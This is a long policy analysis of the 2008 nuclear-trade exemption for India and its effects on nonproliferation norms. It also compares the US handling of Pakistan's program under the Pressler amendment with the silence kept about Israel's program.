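- let India import fuel for its power reactors and save its own uranium for bombs;
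- speed up the arms race in South Asia.

The Arms Control Association and WILPF, an international women's peace organization, lobbied against the exemption on much the same grounds. WILPF also argued that the fuel trade would breach Article I of the NPT by indirectly helping India's weapons program.

Other critics focused on particular countries. Sokolski (2007), in *Gauging U.S.-Indian Strategic Cooperation*, noted that China wanted any exception for India to allow sales to Pakistan too. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* predicted that Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and perhaps Turkey and Egypt would become more likely to build plants that could make bomb material, though the North Korean and Iranian programs would matter more to these countries than India's exemption.

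*Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* (Perkovich, 2010) gave the fullest account of the critics' fears shortly after the vote. Perkovich, a historian of India's bomb program, thought the deal devalued the restraint of states that had given up nuclear weapons. He expected Pakistan to resist a ban on producing bomb material, and North Korea and Iran to cite India's treatment in their own defense.

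Ashley Tellis, an adviser to the Bush administration, made the main nonproliferation case for the deal. He argued that India had kept its nuclear technology to itself by choice and could change its mind, so an agreement with "clearly enforceable benefits and obligations" would make the United States safer. ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, welcomed the deal on the day Bush and Singh announced it, before anyone had negotiated the terms. He later said it would make India a closer partner in nonproliferation. The administration also promised commercial benefits. Rice told Congress in 2006 that orders for just two reactors would create thousands of American jobs, and in September 2008 India told Washington in writing that it intended to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts.

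Nonproliferation was not the Bush administration's main motive. An American official quoted by the Arms Control Association said a 2004 accord that led to the deal was meant to help India "become a major world power in the 21st century." According to Perkovich, the deal's champions persuaded Bush to tell his negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities. The lack of any limit on India's arsenal was therefore deliberate.

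### Does imported fuel free uranium for bombs?

The uranium argument is the critics' most serious claim because, if it is right, every country that sells India reactor fuel is helping it make weapons. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues prepared the standard calculation for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, and published it in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006). The figures below come from their chapter in Sokolski's volume.

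They estimated that India needed 475 tonnes of its own uranium a year: 430 for power reactors without access to foreign fuel, 35 for the two reactors that made weapons plutonium (CIRUS and Dhruva), and 10 for enrichment. Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes, and India was covering the difference from a stockpile that the scientists expected to run out by 2007. "The truth is, we were desperate," an Indian official told the BBC after the 2005 announcement.

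Under India's separation plan, reactors that would otherwise have needed about 300 tonnes of domestic uranium a year could switch to imports. That was as much as India's mines produced. If India also opened a planned mine at Nalgonda in the south, it would have 75 to 125 tonnes a year to spare after 2014.

India could use the surplus to make bomb material in one of its unsafeguarded power reactors. The operators would have to replace the fuel early, because fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time yields plutonium that is less suitable for weapons. A single 220-megawatt reactor run this way full time would make 150 to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year but need an extra 190 tonnes of uranium, or about 130 if India recycled some of the spent fuel. The surplus would be enough to run it this way part of the time, producing an extra 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium a year.

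At five kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for 12 to 20 more warheads a year, compared with four or five from Dhruva. The scientists warned that the reactor's refueling machines might not work that fast. But K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, supported the idea. He wanted to classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that India could "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production."

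Tellis replied in 2006 that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want and was making much less plutonium than it could. The scientists' own figures partly support him, since the weapons program used only about 45 of the 475 tonnes. India could have supplied the program first and left its power stations short of fuel. Without imports, India would have had to choose between bombs and electricity only if it wanted to build bombs much faster.

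India's arsenal has nearly tripled since the 2008 waiver, according to published estimates. Estimates for 2008 were around 60 to 70 warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, put the number at 80 to 100, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) put it at about 172. SIPRI estimated about 190 for January 2026, and the federation gave the same figure that September, as The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports.

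The plutonium estimates do not suggest that imported fuel is why India's arsenal grew. The scientists put India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 500 kilograms in 2006, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* now puts it at 700 kilograms, give or take 160. That increase is less than the Dhruva reactor alone would have produced at the rate the scientists assumed. If India had started following Subrahmanyam's advice in 2014, it would have added more than 500 kilograms on top of that within a decade. India seems instead to have turned more of its existing plutonium into warheads, probably using less in each. The Federation of American Scientists had already expected the arsenal to grow in the 2010s because India was developing new missiles and a submarine to carry them.

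This check would miss any plutonium India had secretly made in a power reactor, because the panel attributes all of India's weapons-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva. The warhead counts are a better test because they are also based on evidence about missiles, aircraft and submarines. The Week reports that more than 160 of the warheads are for launchers already in service, which leaves little sign of a large hidden surplus. India could still have set aside plutonium that it has not made into weapons.

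Some Pakistani analysts make much stronger claims. CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, says India's fuel agreements have led it to divert domestic uranium to weapons. The newspaper *Dawn* once reported that India had enough material for 2,000 bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traced that number to a 2014 assessment by the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed, who counted 15 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium at eight kilograms per warhead, which accounts for nearly 1,900 of the 2,000 bombs.

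Reactor-grade plutonium can be made into a bomb, and India reportedly used some in one of its 1998 tests. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates India's stock at about 10 tonnes but treats it as a reserve that is not directly available for weapons. The deal reduced the danger from this material because India put eight more reactors under safeguards, cutting its projected output of unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium from about 2,000 kilograms in 2007 to 1,250 kilograms a year after 2014.

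### The breeder reactor

India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam could change these numbers more than imported fuel has. It burns reactor-grade plutonium in its core and makes weapons-grade plutonium in a surrounding uranium blanket. Mian and colleagues estimated that it could produce about 130 kilograms a year, enough for more than 25 warheads. India's nuclear chief said in 2006 that the breeder program "just cannot be put on the civilian list," partly because of India's need for a deterrent.

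India's fast breeder reactor has not yet added anything significant to the arsenal. India expected to finish it in 2010, but it first sustained a chain reaction on April 6, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*. Nuclear News' *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) notes that a week later the government had still not said when the reactor would enter operation. Officially, the reactor is a step toward producing power from India's large reserves of thorium.

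The exemption did not create this risk, since India would have built the breeder outside safeguards anyway, but the United States can fairly be criticized for giving up a chance to reduce it. Perkovich thought Washington should have used its offer of nuclear trade to get India to stop making bomb material, as the United States, Russia, Britain, France and, less certainly, China had already stopped. India might well have refused, but because of Bush's instructions, his negotiators never seriously tried to find out whether it would.

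### China and Pakistan

China has sold Pakistan more reactors since the waiver, as critics expected. It had already agreed to supply two at Chashma before it joined the NSG in 2004. Two more started up there in 2016 and 2017, two much larger ones followed near Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and construction of another began at Chashma at the end of 2024. All the operating reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan has no full-scope safeguards and the NSG has never given it a waiver. China says its 2003 agreement with Pakistan covers the sales, which the United States disputed because China had not mentioned the later reactors when it joined the NSG. Governments that had just set aside the full-scope safeguards rule for India were in a weak position to object, and the NSG did not stop the sales. China was a longtime nuclear partner of Pakistan, however, and might have gone ahead even without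 India's waiver.

Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed to begin negotiations after more than ten years of deadlock, but Pakistan prevented them from starting and has opposed them ever since. Its diplomats argue that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile and that the NSG waiver has made the imbalance worse.

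Even without the waiver, Pakistan would have had reason to resist a fissile material cutoff treaty, because since the 1990s it had wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks. The talks also faced a dispute over verification, which India insisted on and the Bush administration wanted to leave out. Still, Pakistan had been willing to let negotiations begin in 1998, and the waiver gave it a new grievance that other governments found hard to dismiss. The deal therefore made it much harder for India to fulfill one of its own promises, to work toward the treaty.

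The exemption's effect on Pakistan's arsenal is less clear. The arsenal has grown from about 60 warheads in 2008 to about 170, according to SIPRI's estimate for January 2026. But Pakistan had planned its third plutonium production reactor, at Khushab, before Bush and Singh made their announcement, as Perkovich acknowledges. Pakistan was already in an arms race with India, and the possibility that India would divert uranium gave Pakistani planners a reason to keep building weapons whether or not India did so.

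### The wider damage that critics expected

The suppliers kept their other restrictions, and in June 2011 they tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Exporters had previously been expected only to "exercise restraint" in selling it. A buyer must now belong to the NPT, have full-scope safeguards, and have no serious unresolved breach of those safeguards. It must also have an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, a regional inspection arrangement. The regional option suits Argentina and Brazil.

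The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines for enrichment and reprocessing, the technology most useful in making bombs, are stricter now than they were before 2008. Members had been discussing stricter criteria since 2004, but India's exemption gave the United States a reason to push for them, because Rice had promised Congress a stricter rule in return for a quick vote. Many Indians complained that the group was taking back part of the "clean waiver."

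No state has left the NPT over India's exemption. Of the countries expected to hedge, South Korea has come closest to doing so. In November 2025 it obtained American support in principle for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civilian purposes. But it had wanted to reprocess for decades, and its main worry is North Korea.

The exemption may have slightly slowed adoption of the Additional Protocol. An official told Perkovich that at least one government had put off adopting it out of dismay at the 2005 announcement. Even so, the number of states with a protocol in force has risen from fewer than 100 in 2008 to more than 140.

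North Korea and Iran did use India's exemption to argue for exceptions of their own. In July 2008 a North Korean diplomat told an American that his country should get its promised reactor before it finished disarming. When the American said this would contradict nonproliferation principles, the diplomat replied, "You did it for India." Some Iranians told Perkovich privately that they hoped the world would accept their enrichment program because Iran was an important country too. In 2010 Russia and China voted for much tougher UN sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran continue some enrichment, but only under strict limits that India never had to accept.

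Perkovich's broader criticism, that the exemption revealed how readily suppliers would put trade ahead of their own rules, is harder to test. He said that Germany supported the waiver largely to keep India from shutting German firms out of government contracts. Diplomats from smaller countries told him that they would have stood with Germany if it had resisted. A group that depends on exporters giving up profitable sales is probably weakened when its members see one another act this way. The Chinese sales to Pakistan are the best evidence of this harm, but China had other motives, so the size of the effect cannot be measured.

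### Which of India's promises made a difference?

India has done most of what it promised in 2005.

| Commitment | Record to 2026 | Would it have happened without the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on 14 power reactors | India completed the list in 2014 | Six of them, yes; the other eight, almost certainly not |
| Additional Protocol | In force since July 2014 | Almost certainly not |
| Testing moratorium | No test since 1998 | Probably |
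| Export controls | Indian law and control lists follow the suppliers' rules | Mostly |
| Work toward a fissile material treaty | No negotiations, and India still makes material for weapons | India already supported a treaty in principle |

The safeguards on the eight extra reactors are the clearest gain, because India can no longer use their plutonium for weapons. But the plan has brought in less of the industry than the 90 percent Srivastava forecast. The eight power reactors that India kept on its military list total about 2,350 megawatts. India's power fleet will reach 9,480 megawatts when its newest reactor enters service, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). Even if every other reactor in the fleet were under safeguards, only about three-quarters of its capacity would be covered.

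The Additional Protocol added little, because India's pared-down version gives inspectors no wider access inside the country.

India had observed its testing moratorium for seven years when Singh restated it in Washington, and has now kept it for 28. The risk of losing foreign fuel and reactors is one reason to continue. But the exemption also made the consequences of a test easier for India to withstand, as Perkovich pointed out. India can now stockpile imported fuel in advance, and suppliers with contracts in India could lose money from sanctions. Nobody will know which effect is stronger unless India is seriously tempted to test.

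India would probably have tightened its export controls anyway. The UN Security Council required every state to have effective controls in 2004, and India's parliament passed an export control law in the spring of 2005, before the joint statement. Between 2016 and 2018, India joined three other export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. The deal probably helped by making India an acceptable member.

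Tellis's argument that India needed a reward to stay responsible is hard to prove or disprove. India has not become a nuclear supplier to states of concern since the exemption, but it was not a major one before. Sokolski wrote, however, that India had earlier allowed sensitive nuclear and rocket technology to reach Iran. Perkovich found it strange to reward India for doing what a responsible nuclear power should do anyway. The administration's strategists answered that "Virtue is not its own reward."

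### Why American companies sold no reactors

The exemption solved India's fuel shortage but did little for American reactor builders. India designed its newest large reactors itself, and the only foreign-built units it has brought into service since 2008 are two Russian ones ordered long before the waiver. One reason is liability for accidents. Sokolski raised this problem in 2007, when he asked whether American vendors would demand insurance or immunity from accident claims before selling reactors to India.

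Under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, a plant's operator pays for the damage, up to a limit, and its equipment suppliers generally do not. India passed a law in 2010 that made it easier to hold suppliers liable. Memories of Bhopal, where a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, were strong that year because a court had just given the plant's Indian managers light sentences. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) explains that section 17(b) of the law let an operator recover its costs from a supplier for hidden defects or substandard services, even if the supplier had meant no harm. Section 46 left room for further lawsuits under other laws.

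A private American company could not easily put a price on that risk, and it had to compete with government-backed Russian and French companies. In 2015 the Obama administration and India tried to get around the liability law with an insurance pool. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that the pool failed to attract companies because the insurance cost too much and would still have left them exposed to claims. Westinghouse's finances were another obstacle. The company hoped to build six reactors at Kovvada, on India's east coast, but went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns in the United States.

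On January 16, 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department took three Indian state organizations off a list that restricted exports to them (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Firm Approved to Build Nuclear Reactors in India*). One was the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where the Dhruva reactor makes plutonium for weapons, and another was the center that designed the fast breeder. Other controls still apply to these organizations, but the change fits poorly with the idea of a strict separation between civilian and military work.

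On March 26, 2025, the Energy Department allowed the American company Holtec to share its design for a small 300-megawatt reactor with three companies in India: its own subsidiary Holtec Asia, the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, and Tata Consulting Engineers. The authorization covers technology and assistance, not a contract for a reactor, and Holtec would still need Indian approval to build one.

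India then passed the SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on December 20, 2025, and replaces both the 2010 liability law and the 1962 act that had reserved nuclear power for the state. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody intended to cause damage. Private Indian companies may build and own nuclear plants, but companies incorporated abroad may not apply for a license themselves. The government keeps control of enrichment and reprocessing.

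The legal change is large but has had little practical effect so far. Oak and Budhwar write that the act came into force with the president's assent, but according to the law firm Fox Mandal, its provisions were still not in force when the government was consulting on the detailed rules in the summer of 2026. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that the draft rules propose a single license for building, owning, operating and decommissioning a reactor. American companies were preparing comments for a September 4 deadline, according to The Free Press Journal's *US nuclear industry readies detailed submission on India's SHANTI rules*.

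Opponents have asked India's Supreme Court to strike down the new liability limits. The operator of even the largest plant would owe at most 30 billion rupees, or about $360 million, which the challengers say is about a fiftieth of the American limit. The judges have called the limit a sensitive policy question but indicated that it would not stop courts from awarding fair compensation. Operators may therefore be unable to rely on the limit, even if suppliers are now much better protected.

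Price may be a bigger obstacle than liability. CSIS cites estimates of about 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour for new nuclear power in India, compared with 3.1 to 3.5 in recent auctions for solar power with storage. India still wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times what it has now, and is seeking American companies' help to build it. When an American industry delegation visited New Delhi in May 2026, the two sides were still reviewing progress on the Westinghouse project at Kovvada, according to New Kerala's *India's Nuclear Expansion* (2026).

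## Can a silently tolerated program be given a formal exemption?

India had openly tested weapons seven years before it began negotiating its exemption, so the talks did not force anyone to acknowledge anything new. A program that other governments have agreed to overlook is harder to exempt, because someone must first acknowledge what the exemption covers. In 1990, an American law forced such an acknowledgment about Pakistan's program. Israel has explored an exemption more than once but has never gone through with it.

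### Pakistan's yearly certificate

The United States never tolerated Pakistan's program as quietly as it did Israel's. In 1979 President Carter suspended aid under the Symington amendment after the United States discovered Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration worked with Congress to waive the amendment for five years, on the condition that Pakistan not test a weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

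Congress soon added a rule for Pakistan alone. Under the Pressler amendment, which Reagan signed on August 8, 1985, Pakistan could receive aid and military equipment only if the president certified in writing each year that it "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Senator Larry Pressler notes in an extract published by Penguin India that he was only one of the sponsors. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment, which revised an earlier draft by Senators Cranston and Glenn, actually favored continued aid.

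A country can enrich uranium to weapons grade and order bomb parts before it "possesses" a device, and in 1987 Reagan's officials had evidence that Pakistan was doing both. In July of that year, American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy a special steel for enrichment centrifuges, and beryllium, which is used in bombs. In August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Pakistan had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia, who had promised Reagan to stay below 5 percent, replied that the US government "will have to accept my word."

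Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Reagan to delay the certificate to keep up the pressure. Reagan signed it on December 17, the day a jury convicted Pervez. He told Congress that aid was "the most effective means for dissuading Pakistan from acquiring nuclear explosive devices." Four weeks later he invoked the Solarz amendment, which cuts off aid over illegal purchases of American goods for a bomb, and waived it in the same document. Representative James Leach had predicted this in July, saying the amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable."

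The yearly certificate also gave officials a reason not to learn too much. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, they feared that certification would become impossible if the Pakistanis told them the truth about the program.

President George H. W. Bush signed the last certificate on October 5, 1989. Bush (1989), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, gives the whole finding in one sentence that repeats the words of the law. Some of his officials later said they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed limits set by earlier administrations. A year later Bush did not certify. Pakistan's program had presumably advanced, but Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan in February 1989, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Norman Wulf, one of Adelman's officials,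 had warned in December 1987 that without nuclear restraint the U.S.-Pakistani relationship was unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war.

Aid stopped, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. They were still undelivered when Pressler spoke about them in the Senate in June 1995 (Congressional Record, 1995). A British diplomatic file, summarized in NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), describes an attempt to repair the damage. Pakistan accepted two American conditions but said that domestic politics ruled out the third, destroying its bomb cores. The American negotiator, Bartholomew, replied that the president could not possibly sign while Pakistan had the cores, and offered to provide political cover if it gave them up. By this standard, having the parts of a bomb counted as having the bomb, as Paul Warnke had argued about Israel in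 1968.

Under the Pressler amendment, the president had to give a yearly assurance that Pakistan did not have the bomb, or aid would stop. While presidents wanted to help Pakistan, they gave the assurance even though their own officials had reason to doubt it. Once a president would no longer give it, he had no legal way to acknowledge the bomb and continue aid in exchange for limits. Dawn's *A leaf from history* includes the argument that Washington should have done roughly that: asked Pakistan to be honest, accepted its weapons as a fact and negotiated safeguards against their spread. The idea looks better in hindsight, because A. Q. Khan, who ran Kahuta, went on to sell enrichment technology to Libya and North Korea. But Congress would have had to rewrite the law first, and Pakistan would have had to stop denying that it had a weapon.

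Congress loosened the amendment in the mid-1990s by adding individual exceptions. The later text, in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2375*, covers only military aid and sales, and it allows delivery of equipment other than F-16s that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990. Pakistan's 1998 tests made it moot whether the country possessed nuclear weapons. In September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions. Pakistan therefore has an acknowledged arsenal and can lawfully receive American aid, but it still has no exemption for nuclear trade.

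### Israel's paper to the suppliers

Israel has never faced a law like the Pressler amendment, so it could decide for itself whether to seek an exemption like the one India was getting. Its supporters disagreed about this from the start. The Forward's *In Plane Sight* (2006) reported that the American Jewish Committee urged Congress to approve the India deal, which seemed a good precedent for Israel. Critics warned that any debate about exceptions would put "an unwelcome spotlight" on Israel's own weapons.

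In March 2007, while the NSG was still considering India, Israel gave the group a paper proposing about a dozen general criteria for nuclear trade with states outside the NPT. Rediff's *Israel playing spoilsport to Indo-US nuclear deal?* (2007) notes that the paper was a "nonpaper," a diplomatic form that lets a government deny having made a proposal. When the paper became public that September, a senior official told Ynet that Israel had not asked for a waiver and only wanted rules that would help states outside the treaty buy less-sensitive technology.

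General criteria suit a government that wants to keep quiet about its weapons program. The waiver for India named the country, and members spent weeks arguing about India's weapons. Under general criteria, a country could qualify on its record of safeguards and export controls without anyone having to request an exemption for it by name. In principle, Israel might have qualified without saying anything about Dimona, since everyone already knew that inspectors did not go there.

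In practice, Israel's proposal caused trouble for India. One criterion was full compliance with earlier nuclear cooperation agreements, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007) said India had broken one with its 1974 test. The association also noted that the criteria did not include ratifying the test ban treaty or ending the production of bomb material. Israel had signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, so its proposal left out a condition that Israel itself did not meet.

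The United States refused to give Israel the same treatment as India, according to The Media Line, and it kept its NSG proposal specific to India. An Israeli source quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy* called this "myopic." The source wanted a principle of "the harder you try, the more you qualify for," and thought it logical to leave the door open to Pakistan as well. The source's position was consistent, but it also shows why Washington refused. The administration was already struggling to persuade the other suppliers to accept an exemption for one country, and general criteria would have extended the debate to Israel and Pakistan.

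### A precedent for Israel?

Avner Cohen's *Why India and Not Israel?*, published in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* in September 2008, soon after the NSG approved India's waiver, argued that Israel had the better record. Israel had been more cautious with its weapons than India, had never publicly disparaged the NPT and had signed the test ban treaty. Cohen thought that suppliers had no principled reason to treat the two differently, and that India got its exemption because it was a rising power next to China.

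Cohen also doubted that Israel knew what it wanted. Over the previous two years, he wrote, Israeli experts had discreetly asked the United States and members of the NSG about changing Israel's status and were told, in effect, "Now is not the time." The effort faded without a leader who cared about the question.

The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan replied the same day. In Varadarajan, *Why India and not Israel?*, he gave three reasons for treating Israel differently:

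- Israel had no pressing need for nuclear energy.
- Israel had worked closely with apartheid South Africa on nuclear weapons, which he called proliferation "on a scale even worse than Pakistan."
- No state could credibly cite India's waiver as an excuse to leave the NPT, but he was willing to bet that an exemption for Israel would have at least half a dozen states in its region talking about leaving.

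Varadarajan's point about energy has held up, especially since Israel found large offshore gas fields soon afterwards. The comparison with Pakistan is exaggerated, because Khan's network supplied several countries and gave Libya a bomb design, while part of Varadarajan's evidence about South Africa concerns the 1979 flash, which experts still dispute. His regional argument is the most serious. He was right that nobody would leave the treaty over India. But Arab governments have put up with Israel's weapons partly because nobody officially confirms them, and a vote to approve nuclear trade with Israel would remove that ambiguity. It is less certain that any of them would leave the treaty, and Varadarajan predicted only that they would talk about it.

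### A protocol for all three holdouts

Cohen had proposed a broader solution four years earlier with Thomas Graham, a former acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Cohen and Graham (2004), *WMD in the Middle East*, they started from the view that amending the NPT to admit the holdouts as nuclear-weapon states was "a political impossibility" and that none of them would disarm soon. They suggested a separate agreement that India, Israel and Pakistan would sign with the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, the governments that receive ratifications of the NPT.

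The three holdouts could keep their programs. In return the protocol could require them to:

- cooperate with international export controls;
- stop testing;
- phase out the production of bomb material;
- promise not to use nuclear weapons first or threaten to.

Cohen and Graham proposed much stricter terms than the United States later set for India, which accepted no binding test ban and no end to production. They also offered less in return, promising a recognized place in the nonproliferation system without mentioning reactors or fuel. Graham later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that he supported the aim of the India deal but had "significant problems" with its terms. After 2008 India had little reason to sign such a protocol, because it already had access to nuclear trade without accepting those limits.

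The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An NPT for Non-Members* (2004), which introduces a second article by Cohen and Graham, says the agreement "would require Israel to acknowledge its nuclear status." Cohen and Graham saw that as an advantage. They complained that the taboo around Israel's weapons prevented American officials from discussing them even with Israel.

Nielsen (2007), in *Engaging India, Israel and Pakistan in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, compared ten proposals for the three holdouts and was skeptical of this one. She argued that the three would gain legitimacy while taking on the kind of disarmament duties that many states think the five recognized powers ignore. Egypt and others might reconsider their commitments, and some might turn to chemical or biological weapons. She also thought Israel was unlikely to change its posture soon.

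Two other proposals in Nielsen's survey tried to avoid parts of the problem. In 1984 M. J. Wilmshurst proposed a code of behavior that each holdout would negotiate with the IAEA in secret. A state would put all its nuclear plants under safeguards except those it considered essential to national security. Israel could perhaps have signed that without explaining what Dimona was for, but each state would have judged its own exceptions, so the code would have limited very little. In 2005 five analysts at the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the holdouts accept the same nonproliferation duties as the five recognized powers through a UN Security Council resolution. The holdouts would get help with security and safety but could not buy reactors. Withholding reactors would have left the suppliers' rule intact but given the holdouts little reason to agree.

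### India and Pakistan apply to the suppliers' group

India's waiver lets it buy from members of the NSG but gives it no vote in the group. The United States endorsed Indian membership in 2010. A seat would give India more than status, because any member can block changes to the guidelines. India could then prevent the others from withdrawing its waiver, and could keep Pakistan out.

Suppliers that regretted the 2008 decision wanted to settle the terms of membership first. Goldschmidt (2011), in *NSG Membership*, argued that the India exemption had undermined the credibility of the nonproliferation system and that membership for states outside the NPT should depend on criteria. India and Pakistan both applied in May 2016. India wanted the group to judge it on its own record, while Pakistan and several members wanted one set of criteria for both applicants. China, the most prominent opponent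 of India's bid, objected to admitting any state outside the NPT. The group did not admit India that June.

Members then asked Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who now heads the IAEA, to find common ground. *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (Davenport, 2017) describes the nine draft commitments he circulated on December 6, 2016. Five concerned safeguards and "clear and strict separation" of civilian facilities from the rest. An applicant would also promise not to use imported goods in unsafeguarded plants or conduct any nuclear test. It would explain its plans regarding the test ban treaty and work toward eliminating nuclear weapons. Finally, a new member from outside the NPT would agree to join the consensus on other such applicants, so that India could not veto Pakistan.

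The draft was written in general terms, but most of it described what India had already done for its waiver. Pakistan's foreign ministry, which had not received the text, said the draft was "clearly discriminatory" if reports about it were accurate. The complaint was partly fair, since Pakistan had no separation plan and no Additional Protocol. But some of the draft was also difficult for India, which in 2008 had refused to make its testing moratorium binding.

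The dispute has no obvious solution. Pakistan and China will see criteria that India meets easily as a disguised exemption, but criteria strict enough to satisfy the skeptics, such as ratifying the test ban treaty, would also keep India out. Because every member has a veto, either side can block a decision. India was still collecting promises of support in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette.

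### The letter of May 4, 2026

In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio during the war with Iran, thirty House Democrats suggested the latest way to move from silent tolerance to formal exemption. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy. The signers included Don Beyer and John Garamendi, who lead a congressional working group on nuclear weapons.

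The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, contains eleven questions. The first three ask what weapons and launchers Israel has, whether it enriches uranium, and how much plutonium Dimona makes. Others ask whether Israel has told Washington when it would use nuclear weapons, whether it has promised not to, and what further strikes on Dimona could do to Americans in the region. The last three ask who forbids officials to discuss the subject and on what authority.

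The signers also asked the administration to rescind any such rule. They noted that the United States openly acknowledges the weapons of every other nuclear-armed state, including North Korea. They were ready to pass legislation if disclosure caused problems under the nonproliferation laws, as Congress had done for India with the Hyde Act. They also cited the presidential waivers for Pakistan.

Rubio kept the policy. In November, Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* reported that Castro was demanding that the administration share its classified information on the program with Congress. Meeting this smaller request would tell lawmakers more about the risks of the war, and American diplomats could still stay silent about the program in public.

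### What a law for Israel would need

The Hyde Act is an odd model for what the letter proposes, because it opened nuclear trade, which the signers did not request for Israel. They were concerned with whether military aid could lawfully continue, and the Pakistani waivers match that more closely.

A law to protect aid to Israel could be a short waiver. Acknowledgment alone would probably not trigger the Symington or Glenn amendments, so the waiver would protect aid in case an investigation found violations in Israel's past purchases. A similar clause in the law on aid to Pakistan lets the president waive the Symington amendment in the national interest, but only for conduct before Congress tightened the sanctions in 1994. An equivalent for Israel would also need to cover the reprocessing and illegal-purchase rules in the Glenn amendment. Its drafters would have to choose a cutoff date, and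 a date later than 1994 would suggest that they knew of something more recent. They could leave the penalties for a future test in place, as Congress did with India.

Selling Israel reactors would take much more. Congress would have to waive the same parts of sections 123, 128 and 129 of the Atomic Energy Act as it did for India, including the penalty for past tests, in case a president ever concluded that the 1979 flash was an Israeli test. These waivers would not bind other suppliers. If Congress wanted their agreement, as it did for India, any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could refuse. The group has failed for ten years to agree on admitting India, even though it had already approved trade with India.

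The disclosures would also differ. To protect aid, the American government would have to say that Israel has nuclear weapons, but Israel would not formally have to say anything. Congress could hardly excuse past purchases, however, without asking what they were. Israel may consider details of those purchases more sensitive than the existence of the weapons, since they could expose suppliers and methods.

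To qualify for nuclear trade, Israel would have to give the IAEA a list of civilian facilities. The research reactor at Soreq is already under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association, so the important fact would be that the list omitted Dimona. Israel would not have to reveal how many warheads it has or how much plutonium it has made. India has never published either figure, and neither the Hyde Act nor the NSG waiver required it to. An exemption could therefore leave the letter's first three questions largely unanswered.

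## Which route did more damage to nonproliferation norms?

India's exemption probably did more damage to the nonproliferation norm than the silence about Israel did, if one counts only the harm that a different arrangement would have avoided. The exemption changed a written rule and made it harder for suppliers to object to one another's sales. The silence caused more bitterness among the treaty's members, but Israel's arsenal would have caused much of that bitterness even if everyone had admitted it existed. The difference is fairly small, and the silence was more damaging if one cares mainly about the members' willingness to accept new obligations.

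### The case for hiding an exception

People often follow a rule partly because they assume nearly everyone else does. Studies of drinking and tax reporting have found that people can become more willing to break the rules when they learn how many others do. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson applied this idea to governments in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). They argue that exposing a violation can weaken an international rule in two ways. It can make governments more pessimistic about how widely the rule is followed, so they expect less disgrace if they cheat too. It can also reveal a threat, such as a rival's bomb, that may lead a government to want a bomb of its own.

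The formal model has three countries. A possible violator decides whether to build a bomb, and only an enforcer with good intelligence finds out. An enforcer that discovers a bomb either publishes the evidence or hides it and ends up slightly worse off for doing so. After publication, the violator can give up the bomb or keep it and be punished. A bystander, which knows only what the enforcer has published, then decides whether to build a bomb as well.

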